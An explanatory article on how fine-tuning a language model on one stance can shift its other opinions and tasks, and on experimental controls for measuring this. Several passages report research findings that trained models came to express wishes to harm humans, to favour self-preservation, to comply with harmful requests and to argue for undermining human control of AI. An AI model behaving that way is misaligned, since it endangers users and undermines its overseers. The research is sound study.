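# Whether a stance learned in fine-tuning spills over into a language model's other tasks

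## What it means for a stance to spill over

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. Most then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A developer can use a few hundred examples to make a model argue against abortion or claim to be conscious. A model's stance is the side it takes when it answers a question on which people disagree. Spillover is a change that fine-tuning causes in a model's behaviour outside the topic of the fine-tuning data. The extent of spillover matters to anyone who adapts a model for one narrow purpose and then lets people use it for others.

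### One model, four requests

Suppose a developer takes a model, called the starting model, and fine-tunes it on several hundred questions about abortion, each with an answer that opposes it. A user then asks the fine-tuned model whether abortion should be legal in the first three months, in wording that was not in the training data. The user also asks whether the state should restrict gun sales, and which film to watch on a Friday night. Finally, the user gives the model a sentence in which a developer argued with a designer because somebody did not like the design, and asks whether "he" or "she" should replace "somebody". *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) gives this sentence as an example from WinoBias, a test of gender bias.

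The abortion question is a directly related query, which is about the trained topic but worded differently. The gun question is a tangential query, which is about another topic where people's views tend to be predictable from their views on the trained topic. The film and pronoun examples are applied tasks, which do not call for an opinion.

These levels are a matter of degree. How well one opinion predicts another depends on the topic and the country. *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* (2024) uses abortion as a test topic because views on it map well onto political attitudes. It also uses Catalan independence, which has more supporters on the left but does not map directly onto those attitudes. A model trained on Catalan independence would therefore have fewer obvious tangential queries. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham,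 Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) hand-picked test categories at varying distances from the training data, from criminal justice to food and holidays to whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

The ordering also mixes two kinds of difference, in subject and in task. The gun question changes the subject, but the task is still to give an opinion. Advice to a woman with an unplanned pregnancy keeps the subject but changes the task, and the film request changes both. A stance could spill over to new subjects but not new tasks, or the reverse, so a result on gun control does not show whether the stance affects pregnancy advice.

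### How training changes a model, and how a prompt does

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write the model as a function $f$ that turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one):

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$, including the user's prompt, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, usually billions of numbers. So there are two ways to change what a given model writes. A developer can alter $\theta$, or anyone can alter $x_{<t}$.

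Supervised fine-tuning alters $\theta$. The developer supplies prompts $x$ with desired answers $y$, and the training program measures how improbable the model finds each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

It then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower this number, moves each weight a little that way, and goes on to the next example. Nothing in the formula refers to a topic or an opinion. Spillover is possible because the same weights also produce the answers about guns and films.

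Fine-tuning is usually meant to produce broad effects from narrow data. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that a model fresh from its first training may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with a similar question about Germany. After training on perhaps a thousand to thirteen thousand pairs of prompts and good answers, the model answers questions in general, including those on topics absent from the pairs. Developers want that generalisation. Spillover of a stance would be the same kind of generalisation, though developers may not want it.

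Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to carry out the training. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds on top:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and of columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of that. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used rank 8 with $\alpha = 8$ on a Llama model of 8 billion weights. A change this small can still affect many subjects. The rank limits how many independent directions the change has, but the change affects any input whose internal representation has a component along those directions, whether the input concerns abortion or films.

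Direct preference optimization (DPO) differs in what it learns from. Each example holds a prompt $x$, an answer to favour $y_a$ and an answer to disfavour $y_b$. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* states the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_a|x)}{\pi_{REF}(y_a|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_b|x)}{\pi_{REF}(y_b|x)}\right)\right]$$

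In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{REF}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) describes the usual order, in which supervised fine-tuning comes first and produces the reference model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to a departure from the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. If the model starts out identical to its reference, both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the favoured answer becomes more probable relative to the disfavoured one.

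If $y_a$ opposes abortion, $y_b$ defends it, and the two answers are otherwise similar in length and tone, the features they share largely cancel in DPO's subtraction. Supervised fine-tuning has no second answer to subtract, so the model learns the answers' length and tone along with their stance. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses DPO to instil one chosen value and then looks for changes in others.

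A persona is a consistent character, with its own opinions and manner, that a model expresses in its answers. A user can request one by writing at the start of the conversation that the model is a conservative who opposes abortion. This prompt changes the preceding tokens, $x_{<t}$, but not the model's weights, so its effect ends when the text is removed. The prompt also names the character explicitly, while the fine-tuning data contain only answers, which at most imply one.

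A model prompted to take a stance can behave very differently from one trained to hold it. Graham and colleagues looked at a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to claim consciousness. It averaged 31.5 per cent on the related preferences tested. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few training examples in the prompt instead of training on them, gave 27.4 per cent, and a persona prompt gave 82.3 per cent. In Graham and colleagues' own political experiments, persona prompts changed the tone strongly but the underlying ideology less coherently. On this evidence, a persona prompt is a poor substitute for a model with a trained stance.

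### What the model may have learned

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the model gives the desired answers to the abortion questions in its training data. It may have learned only to repeat certain sentences after certain questions. It may have learned a position, which it expresses however the question is asked. Or it may have learned to answer as a person with that position would. We couldn't tell these possibilities apart from its answers to the training questions, but they lead to different predictions about how it will respond to other questions and tasks.

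| What the model learned | Directly related query | Tangential query | Applied task |
|---|---|---|---|
| To repeat a sentence | Opposes abortion only when the wording is close to the training data | No change of view, though the sentence may turn up out of place | No change, with the same exception |
| To hold a position | Opposes abortion in any wording | No change on guns | Change only where abortion bears on the task, as in pregnancy advice |
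| To act as such a person would | Opposes abortion in any wording, with that person's reasons and tone | Moves towards what opponents of abortion tend to say about guns | Suggests films such a person might like; changes a pronoun only if such a person would read the sentence differently |

The contrast between repeating a stance and holding it has a close parallel in work on facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a Llama model, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They then gave the model tasks where a claim was relevant but not asked about directly, such as writing code for a smart oven. The model applied most of the claims in these tasks, whether they came from fine-tuning on tens of thousands of generated documents or from a persuasive prompt. But when a second model argued against a claim over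 several turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

However, an oven's temperature affects how code for the oven should be written, whereas opposition to abortion doesn't imply any view on gun law, even though people who hold one view often hold a particular view on the other. So the experiment on facts supports spread to tasks where the learned fact is relevant, and holding a position predicts no more than that. Spread from abortion to guns requires a further explanation, and a model learning to act as a certain sort of person could explain it.

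Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this into a general account of fine-tuning. On their view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what that character is like. They apply this to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. A model trained to write insecure code may express a wish to harm humans, because the insecure code is evidence of a malicious author. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

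The gun question is the most informative of the four, because only the third row of the table predicts a change of view there. The pronoun question is much less informative, because opponents of abortion presumably read most pronouns as everyone else does. An unchanged pronoun would therefore be very weak evidence against the idea that the model had taken on a character. Changed answers can also mislead. Slocum and colleagues had to add ordinary web text to their training data, and a marker before each planted document, because the model otherwise tended to bring up the planted fact in reply to unrelated questions. Simply counting altered answers would mean treating that as spillover, even though no other view had changed. Fine-tuning of any kind can also disturb a model, so experimenters compare the model with a neutral control (trained on similar data without a stance) or train an opposite-stance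 pair (two models that differ only in the side their training data takes).

### Two expectations

Training a model to express one opinion may also change its others, because opinions are correlated in human writing and the model is first trained to predict such writing. A passage that opposes abortion makes some later sentences about guns, schools or religion more likely than others. Learning this pattern improves the model's predictions, so the association is already in the weights before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on answers about abortion can then either teach the model an exception for that topic or shift its general estimate of who is speaking. If the second change is easier, the model's answers about gun control will shift even though no training example mentions it, and its taste in films may shift too.

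Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can shift its answers on others. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers, and its responses on criminal justice and the environment moved in the same direction. Its everyday preferences, such as food, moved less, and its responses on jigsaw puzzles hardly moved. But a model may not connect views in the way people expect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected that training a model to prefer coastal teams would make it more liberal and that training it to prefer Southern teams would make it more conservative. Both models' political answers differed substantially from the starting model's, but they mostly resembled each other and showed no clear lean. A model can also recognize a person's ideology without applying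 it to a related question. Timoneda had users reveal their politics to six commercial assistants, discuss abortion and then ask about gun control. The assistants could infer a user's general ideology, but only Grok adapted its gun-control answers to it.

The opposite expectation is that applied tasks will stay the same, because a model does them using patterns that don't involve opinions. On this view, a model can oppose abortion whenever someone asks and still recommend the same films as before. A film request resembles many earlier ones, and genre, mood and popularity are enough to predict a good reply. Working out what a pronoun refers to depends on grammar and on which words usually accompany which occupations, and the model learned both from far more text than a few hundred abortion answers. The fine-tuning loss is the same whether or not the film recommendations change, so training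 doesn't push them in any direction.

This argument is strong for the pronoun and weaker for the film. A loss that does not directly change the recommendations does not keep them fixed either. If training shifts the model's general estimate of the speaker, recommendations that depend on that estimate will shift too. Whether they do depend on it is an empirical question, and studies of models without a specially trained stance disagree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned items from psychological questionnaires into realistic requests for advice and found, across 25 models, that the values a model reported poorly predicted what it recommended. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found a strong correlation between models' stated environmental views and the climate benefit of the behaviour they recommended. Both results are correlational, and a correlation across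 models could exist even if no single model's recommendations would change when it was trained on a new view.

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) point out this gap in *Think Again!*, a study from IBM Research. They asked ten models direct questions on 20 topics, including abortion. In the introduction, they warn that a model with a stance on abortion could steer people who seek advice towards doctors or organisations that share it. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they write that a model that states a pro-life belief "may not carry that position into downstream tasks, such as advising a user". They did not test whether it does, and left a benchmark for this to future work. Their results give some reason for the caution, since even two ways of asking for an opinion produced different results. When asked outright which side they favoured, the models often came out less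 progressive than they did in their answers to the individual questions.

Kour and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their remark concerns stances that models already have. They also asked whether training a model to be neutral on one controversy would make it more neutral on related or opposing ones, but they did not test this either. If neutrality did spread this way, developers could train it on a few topics instead of all of them.

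## How experiments separate a stance from the other effects of fine-tuning

The obvious way to measure spillover is to ask the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same questions about another topic and subtract one score from the other. This difference reflects every effect of the fine-tuning on those answers, and the stance may account for only a small part of it.

Many assistants avoid taking sides on abortion or gun control. Fine-tuning one on a few hundred examples that take a side on abortion can teach it to give opinions in general. It may then take a side on gun control too, which would move its score away from the middle of a scale from opposition to support.

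Tone can have a large effect too. Graham and colleagues wrote their right-leaning economics answers in dry academic prose, then rewrote them in an ordinary chatbot style with the same content. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), fine-tuning on the academic version moved GPT-4.1's answers on criminal justice 0.32 to the right, compared with 0.11 for the chatbot version.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less coherent, so its answers vary more at random. If the model always rated its support for something at 9 out of 9 before fine-tuning, this variation can only lower the average, which looks like a change of view.

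Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* how often such shifts occur without political training data. They fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one political and one non-political for each of four kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions. They gave every model the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements yield a social and an economic score. Fine-tuning on the non-political data shifted the social score significantly in at least three of the four tasks for every model, and fine-tuning on the political data did so no more often. The number of tasks that shifted the economic score varied more, from one to all four.

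A shift from the starting model is therefore weak evidence of a stance's effect, since fine-tuning on text with no politics in it so regularly produces one. A stance could still add an effect of its own, because the political datasets didn't argue consistently for one side, and a count of significant shifts doesn't measure their size or direction.

### Opposite-stance pairs and neutral controls

An opposite-stance pair removes the effects that both sides' training data have in common. The experimenters write two answers to each training question, one for and one against, matched in length, tone and confidence, and train one copy of the model on each set of answers. Both copies learn to give opinions and pick up the tone, and ideally they lose about the same amount of coherence. Subtracting one copy's score from the other's cancels these shared changes.

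A neutral control measures the shared changes directly, because its training data have the same form but no stance.

In an invented example, a developer trains one copy of a model to defend abortion rights and another to oppose them, plus a neutral control. The developer then asks all three about gun control and scores their answers from −1 (opposes gun control) to 1 (supports it).

| Model (invented scores) | Score | Minus starting model | Minus neutral control |
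|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.05 | – | −0.15 |
| Trained for abortion rights | 0.30 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Trained against abortion rights | 0.10 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Neutral control | 0.20 | +0.15 | – |

Anyone who looked only at the differences from the starting model would conclude that training for abortion rights has a strong effect on gun control, and that training against them has a weak effect in the same direction. Both conclusions are wrong. The pair gives

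$$\text{stance} = \frac{s_{pro}-s_{anti}}{2} = \frac{0.30-0.10}{2} = 0.10$$

$$\text{drift} = \frac{s_{pro}+s_{anti}}{2}-s_{start} = 0.20-0.05 = 0.15$$

where drift is the change that both copies share. The stance moves the model by 0.10 each way, and drift adds 0.15 to both copies. In the copy trained against abortion rights, the drift is larger than the stance's effect and hides it.

The formula assumes that the two stances have effects of equal size, so testing this requires the control as well as the pair. Here the control scores 0.20, halfway between the two copies, so the assumption holds. If the control had scored 0.28 and the copies' scores were the same, training for abortion rights would have added 0.02 and training against them would have taken away 0.18.

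It is hard to make a control neutral. A control trained on answers that weigh both sides of each question learns to hedge, while the pair learns to commit to a view. A control trained on firm opinions about something harmless, such as the best shape of pasta, also learns to commit, but on a different subject. Answers meant to be balanced may still favor one side. Graham and colleagues trained a control on balanced answers to their economics questions, and it ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. They take this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications.

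In their results on criminal justice, right-leaning training appears stronger than left-leaning training when measured from the starting model (0.32 against 0.20), but weaker when measured from the balanced control (0.21 against 0.31). The order reverses because the control itself moved 0.11 to the right.

Their repeat of the experiment on Gemma-3, an open model from Google, gave less clear results. They had GPT-4.1 score the political lean of the model's written answers, and they also had the model choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The figures below are changes from the starting model, and negative numbers mean a move to the right. The last two rows apply the formulas above to these changes.

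| Gemma-3 after economics training | Written answers | Choice of A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning data | −0.039 | −0.179 |
| Left-leaning data | +0.087 | +0.069 |
| Balanced data | −0.060 | −0.065 |
| Stance (half the gap within the pair) | 0.063 | 0.124 |
| Drift (midpoint of the pair) | +0.024 | −0.055 |

In the A-or-B test, the control scores close to midway between the left-trained and right-trained models, much as in the invented example. In the written answers, it scores further right than the right-trained model. That ordering may be chance, since the 95 per cent intervals for these two models just overlap and each model comes from a single training run. The left-trained and right-trained models differ clearly on both measures, which is firmer evidence that the side taken in the data mattered.

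### The sports-team study

Terry's study of sports preferences compares two fine-tuned models but has no neutral control. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one-line exchanges in which the question was always which sports team the model liked best. One copy's data had 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the other's had 99 naming teams from the South. Some Southern states, such as Florida, are also coastal, and Terry does not explain how the datasets divided their teams, so the contrast may be weaker than it appears.

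Terry then asked the models nine questions, fixed in advance, about gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, immigration, the immigration-enforcement agency ICE, welfare, climate change and the two main US parties. Each model had to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of its five most likely answers. On eight of the nine questions, the starting model put more than 95 per cent of the probability on one digit. Both fine-tuned copies spread the probability more widely. They occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the starting model answered 9 with near certainty. They often rated ICE at 0, while the starting model rated it at 5.

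Both copies changed a lot from the starting model, but they mostly moved together, so most of the change must come from something their datasets had in common. For example, both became more favourable to gun rights and to abortion, a combination that matches neither party's position.

Terry offers two explanations for the wider spread. The copies may have learned to express opinions, which the starting model usually denies having, because their training data consist entirely of requests for an opinion and unhesitating answers. Or they may have become less coherent, and the spread may be noise. When Terry asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings, some explanations contradicted the rating or were gibberish, which is some evidence for noise. Asked about a rating of 1 for gay marriage, one model answered, "My response should have been a 9". The copy trained on coastal teams was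 the less coherent of the two, which further complicates the comparison, because a loss of coherence cancels within a pair only if it is equal in both copies.

If a control trained on favourite fruits, for example, gave the same scattered political answers, sport would not be the cause. The study is good evidence that a hundred trivial opinions can disturb a model's political answers, but it offers no evidence that the model linked regions to their politics. Nine questions and one training run per copy are too few to rule out a weak link.

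### Training on nothing in particular

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured drift much more thoroughly. They studied 24 traits, such as power-seeking, agreeableness, willingness to take risks and claiming to be sentient. Most of these are dispositions rather than stances on a contested topic, but the method also applies to stances. For each trait, they fine-tuned a model on 50 answers that display it, then measured all the other traits on at least 100 test questions each. They did this with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before its training as an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a larger model from Nvidia. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored every answer from 0 to 100. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1.0 equals one standard deviation across individual test questions.

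They also trained three copies of each model on "nothing in particular" datasets, which were built the same way but targeted no trait. On Qwen3.5-9B, this training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. An experimenter who attributed all of a typical shift to the trained trait could therefore be badly wrong.

The second estimate of drift is the average shift in a trait across all the runs that targeted some other trait. By this measure, Qwen3.5-9B came to claim sentience more (by 0.72), to refuse fewer harmful requests (0.56) and to care less about the user (0.99). After training on nothing in particular, the shifts were only 0.15, 0.15 and 0.34. Part of the difference may arise because the 24 traits overlap. Training on several related traits can push another trait the same way each time, and the average counts this effect of the content as drift.

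Qwen3.5-9B also drifted consistently towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the character the developer's later training gave the model.

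The researchers then asked how well they could forecast the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured effects.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average shift from training on other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
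| Reinforcement learning on the same model, with the trait as reward | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | about 0.35 |
| Shift from training on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between the matching traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The effect in the reverse direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

The drift forecast did better than Claude's predictions and as well as the system prompt, even though, unlike Claude's predictions, it used no information about which trait the researchers were training. The best forecast, which came from other models, may also have succeeded partly because of drift, if the models drift alike. Drift can't explain the success of the human correlations, because they come from psychology and not from any training run. Their correlation of 0.32 with the spillover suggests that some of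 it depends on the content of the trait, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

Drift may also account for part of the study's more alarming results. Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three models, but on Qwen3.5-9B, training on other traits raised it by 0.56 on average. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a harmless-looking trait on a worrying one. But harmless training raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait, so some of the 1.10 may have little to do with sentience.

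In a side experiment with an older dataset, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models, which were not written to show any particular trait. The Llama model moved towards the character of the model that had written the answers. The correlation was strongest when Qwen3-8B was the writer (0.90) and weaker with GPT-4.1-mini (0.71). With Nemotron it was only 0.38, which is no better than chance. A control whose answers come from a different writer than the pair's would therefore introduce that writer's character too.

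The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in their study. They ran each targeted training only once, so the measured effects include chance differences between runs. They also note that natural answers never display one trait alone.

### Learning to argue

Fine-tuning can also change how a model argues, which is easy to mistake for a change of opinion in a stance experiment. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on persuasive arguments about harmless and fairly unpolarised claims. They started with 1,294 arguments on 56 claims and removed the 280 that used deception. The remaining arguments had no political side in common and trained the model to argue for whatever claim it was given.

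The test used 600 other claims in six categories. For each claim, a simulated user expressed disbelief, and a judge model decided whether the model's reply tried, without being asked, to persuade the user that the claim was true. The share of replies that did so rose from 23 to 59 per cent on conspiracy theories, from 59 to 72 per cent on harmless matters of opinion, from 25 to 33 per cent on claims in favour of undermining human control of AI, and from 0 to 4 per cent on plainly harmful claims. If the claims are divided evenly, each category has about 100, and chance could account for the rises of 4 and 8 points but not the rise of 36.

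On controversial claims, the rate fell only from 78 to 77 per cent, but this could hide a real change. The test counted only arguments for a claim, so if the model began to argue for some claims and against others, the two changes could cancel out. In one published example, the user rejected the claim that abortion should be illegal in all circumstances. The original model presented both sides, while the fine-tuned model disagreed with the user and argued that only extreme circumstances justify an abortion.

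The training data behind that reply contained no conservative stance, and the model seems to have learned to contradict the user. If the data had been about gun rights, the same reply would look like a conservative stance spreading from one topic to another. Training two copies of the model on opposite stances would separate the two effects, because both copies would learn to contradict the user, so that habit would not explain a difference between them. A control trained on balanced answers would not learn the habit, so comparing the model with it would leave the two effects mixed.

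Chang and colleagues also trained the model on answers from an "evil" character, with different results. The model's attempts to persuade rose from 0 to 82 per cent on plainly harmful claims but fell from 91 to 6 per cent on harmless true ones. A general habit of arguing would not produce that fall. It therefore helps to test several categories of claim where the expected changes differ in direction, because a change of character can raise attempts to persuade on some and lower them on others, while a change of manner tends to raise them on all.

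### What a null result can show

An experiment may find no difference on a tangential topic or an applied task. How much this means depends mostly on how many questions it used. Suppose that two models each answer 200 yes-or-no prompts and that each says yes about half the time. The standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

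and the 95 per cent interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or about plus or minus 10 percentage points. If the observed difference is zero, the true effect could still be 8 points in either direction. An experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 10 points only about half the time. It would need an effect of about 14 points to have an 80 per cent chance.

Effects smaller than this can matter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, reports 52 biases of 1.5 to 6 points, averaging 3.4. Finding them took between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs, and even then a third of the intervals included zero. A test with 200 prompts would miss most effects of this size. The simple comparison above needs more than 2,100 prompts per model to narrow the interval to plus or minus 3 points.

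Other ways to gain precision take less work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, because almost any model says yes to some questions, and this variation cancels in the comparison. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest effect the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. An opposite-stance pair improves precision further if the two stances have equal and opposite effects. The effect of the stance is then half the gap between the copies, so the 10-point interval for the gap becomes a 5-point interval for the effect.

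A result can look more precise than it is. If the 200 prompts are ten rewordings each of 20 questions, they hold much less information than 200 separate questions. Miller found that accounting for such grouping made the standard error on one reading test three times larger. Experimenters also need to repeat the training to learn how much the result would change between runs, however many prompts they use. Kamal and colleagues trained three copies of each model on one of their datasets and found no significant variation. This is reassuring for that dataset and test, but others may vary more.

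A null result also means little if the model never learned the stance. If training failed to make a model oppose abortion, for example, the model's unchanged behavior on other tasks isn't evidence that opposition to abortion doesn't spread. The fine-tuned model should therefore first show the stance on directly related queries. Hunter and colleagues applied a similar rule and excluded 24 of their 240 runs because training had barely changed the trait it targeted.

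### The format of the answers

The same fine-tuned model can show a large shift in one answer format and a small one in another. In the Gemma-3 results above, right-leaning data had the smaller effect on written answers and the larger effect on A-or-B choices. When Graham and colleagues trained a version on a classical-music snob's opinions, its written answers moved 0.013 to the left, within the margin of error, and its choices moved 0.124 to the right. The two tests used different questions and scales, so the sizes of the shifts aren't exactly comparable, but a study that had used only one of the tests would have reached a different conclusion.

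Researchers disagree about how forced choices affect models' answers in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the evidence. In one study, the models' choices looked close to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural effects became stronger when the models could answer freely, and in a third, answers were fairly consistent between formats.

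A known weakness of agree-or-disagree scales is that models tend to agree. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) therefore supplements a five-point scale with open-text answers, which are also closer to how people use assistants. The tendency to agree matters for spillover because fine-tuning may strengthen it. If agreeing with most statements on a questionnaire means taking the conservative side, a model that has become more agreeable will appear more conservative. Experimenters can prevent this by wording half of the statements the other way round. Comparing the two copies in an opposite-stance pair also removes the effect, if both have become equally agreeable.

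### Models as judges

Open-text answers need someone to score them, and usually another model does it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how the judge's mistakes affect the result. Let $\theta$ be the true share of a model's answers that have some property, such as leaning right. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge recognises such an answer, and $q_0$ the chance that it correctly clears one without the property. The share that the judge reports is then

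$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

A judge labels responses that express the stance correctly with probability $q_1$, and those that don't with probability $q_0$. If these probabilities are the same for two models, the measured difference between the models equals the true difference multiplied by $q_1+q_0-1$. When both probabilities are 0.8, a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 6, so the judge's errors make spillover look smaller but don't produce it where there is none.

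The judge's mistakes are more serious when they are more frequent for one model than for the other. Suppose that half of each model's answers lean right, and that the judge recognises 80 per cent of these. It wrongly flags 20 per cent of the first model's other answers, but 40 per cent of the second's, because it misclassifies their dry tone as conservative. It will then report 50 per cent for the first model and 60 per cent for the second, although both lean right equally often. Since fine-tuning changes tone, this error is more likely in a comparison between a fine-tuned model and its starting model than between two models with matched tone.

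Fiedler's tests on exam questions found such differences. In biology, one judge's $q_1+q_0-1$ was 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers and only 0.09 for a Gemma model's, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but the same judge's raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point difference in the opposite direction.

The usual remedy is to have people label a sample of the answers, use those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, and use the rates to estimate the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for this whose confidence intervals account for uncertainty in the error rates. But Fiedler shows that error rates estimated on one model's answers can distort the result for another, sometimes enough to reverse the sign of a comparison. For an opposite-stance pair, people therefore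 need to label answers from both copies.

Spillover studies often check one judge model's scores against another's. Hunter and colleagues had a second model re-score 1,200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.92 with the first model's scores. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on which of the two models did the scoring. But two models can make the same mistake, and the researchers compared the scores with human judgement only in spot checks.

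## Experiments on other opinions

Most experiments on trained stances measure spillover by asking the model for opinions on other subjects. The task is the same as in training, so the results are relevant to tangential queries but hardly relevant to applied tasks.

### Six political topics

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained pairs of models to take opposite stances on each of six American political topics, then tested every model on all six. Their dataset, IdeoINST, has about 1,000 questions each on guns and crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. They started with Pew Research Center survey questions, had GPT-4 write similar ones, and had it answer each question twice, once from the left and once from the right, without naming the leaning. Before training on one topic, they removed questions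 that also touched on any of the other five.

To score a model on topic $t$, GPT-4 labelled each of its answers left, neutral or right. The bias score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones:

$$S^{t} = p^{t}_{right} - p^{t}_{left}$$

It runs from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). If $M$ is the starting model and $M^{t}_{l}$ is the same model after training on topic $t$ with leaning $l$, the shift on another topic $t'$ is

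$$S^{t'}(M^{t}_{l}) - S^{t'}(M)$$

which can be anything from −2 to 2. Chen and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The table gives the scores after training on immigration, calculated from the label shares they report. The last column is half the gap between the two copies, the measure of a stance's effect introduced above.

| Model and topic tested | Start | Left-leaning data | Right-leaning data | Half the gap |
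|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, guns | −0.06 | −0.57 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, economy | −0.66 | −0.86 | −0.18 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B, gender | −0.78 | −0.93 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, race | −0.83 | −0.93 | −0.19 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-7B, science | 0.00 | −0.47 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5, guns | −0.11 | −0.82 | +0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5, economy | −0.78 | −0.97 | +0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5, gender | −0.85 | −0.96 | +0.40 | 0.68 |
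| GPT-3.5, race | −0.82 | −0.97 | +0.53 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, science | −0.52 | −0.60 | +0.16 | 0.38 |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on immigration answers shifted its stance on every other topic in the same direction. When trained on right-leaning answers, it went from mostly left-leaning to mostly right-leaning on guns, the economy, gender and race. Copies trained on left-leaning answers moved less on most topics because a model that starts at −0.83 can't move much further left.

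Right-leaning training on immigration moved Llama-2-7B's answers on guns about 0.2 to the left, so the shift formula gives the wrong sign for the example Chen and colleagues use to illustrate spillover. The left-trained copy moved further left, by about 0.5, so the stance still made a difference in the expected direction. But the two copies drifted left by 0.35 on average, which was more than the stance's effect. Training Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 instructions and answers, also moved it to the left, though Chen and colleagues suspect that Alpaca has some political content.

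The scores may exaggerate the size of these shifts, because the template for collecting the models' answers asks for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". A model with only a slight lean may then pick the same side nearly every time and score close to 1 or −1. Three human annotators agreed fairly well with GPT-4's labels (a kappa of 0.70 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the sample they checked came from the dataset's own answers, which GPT-4 had written.

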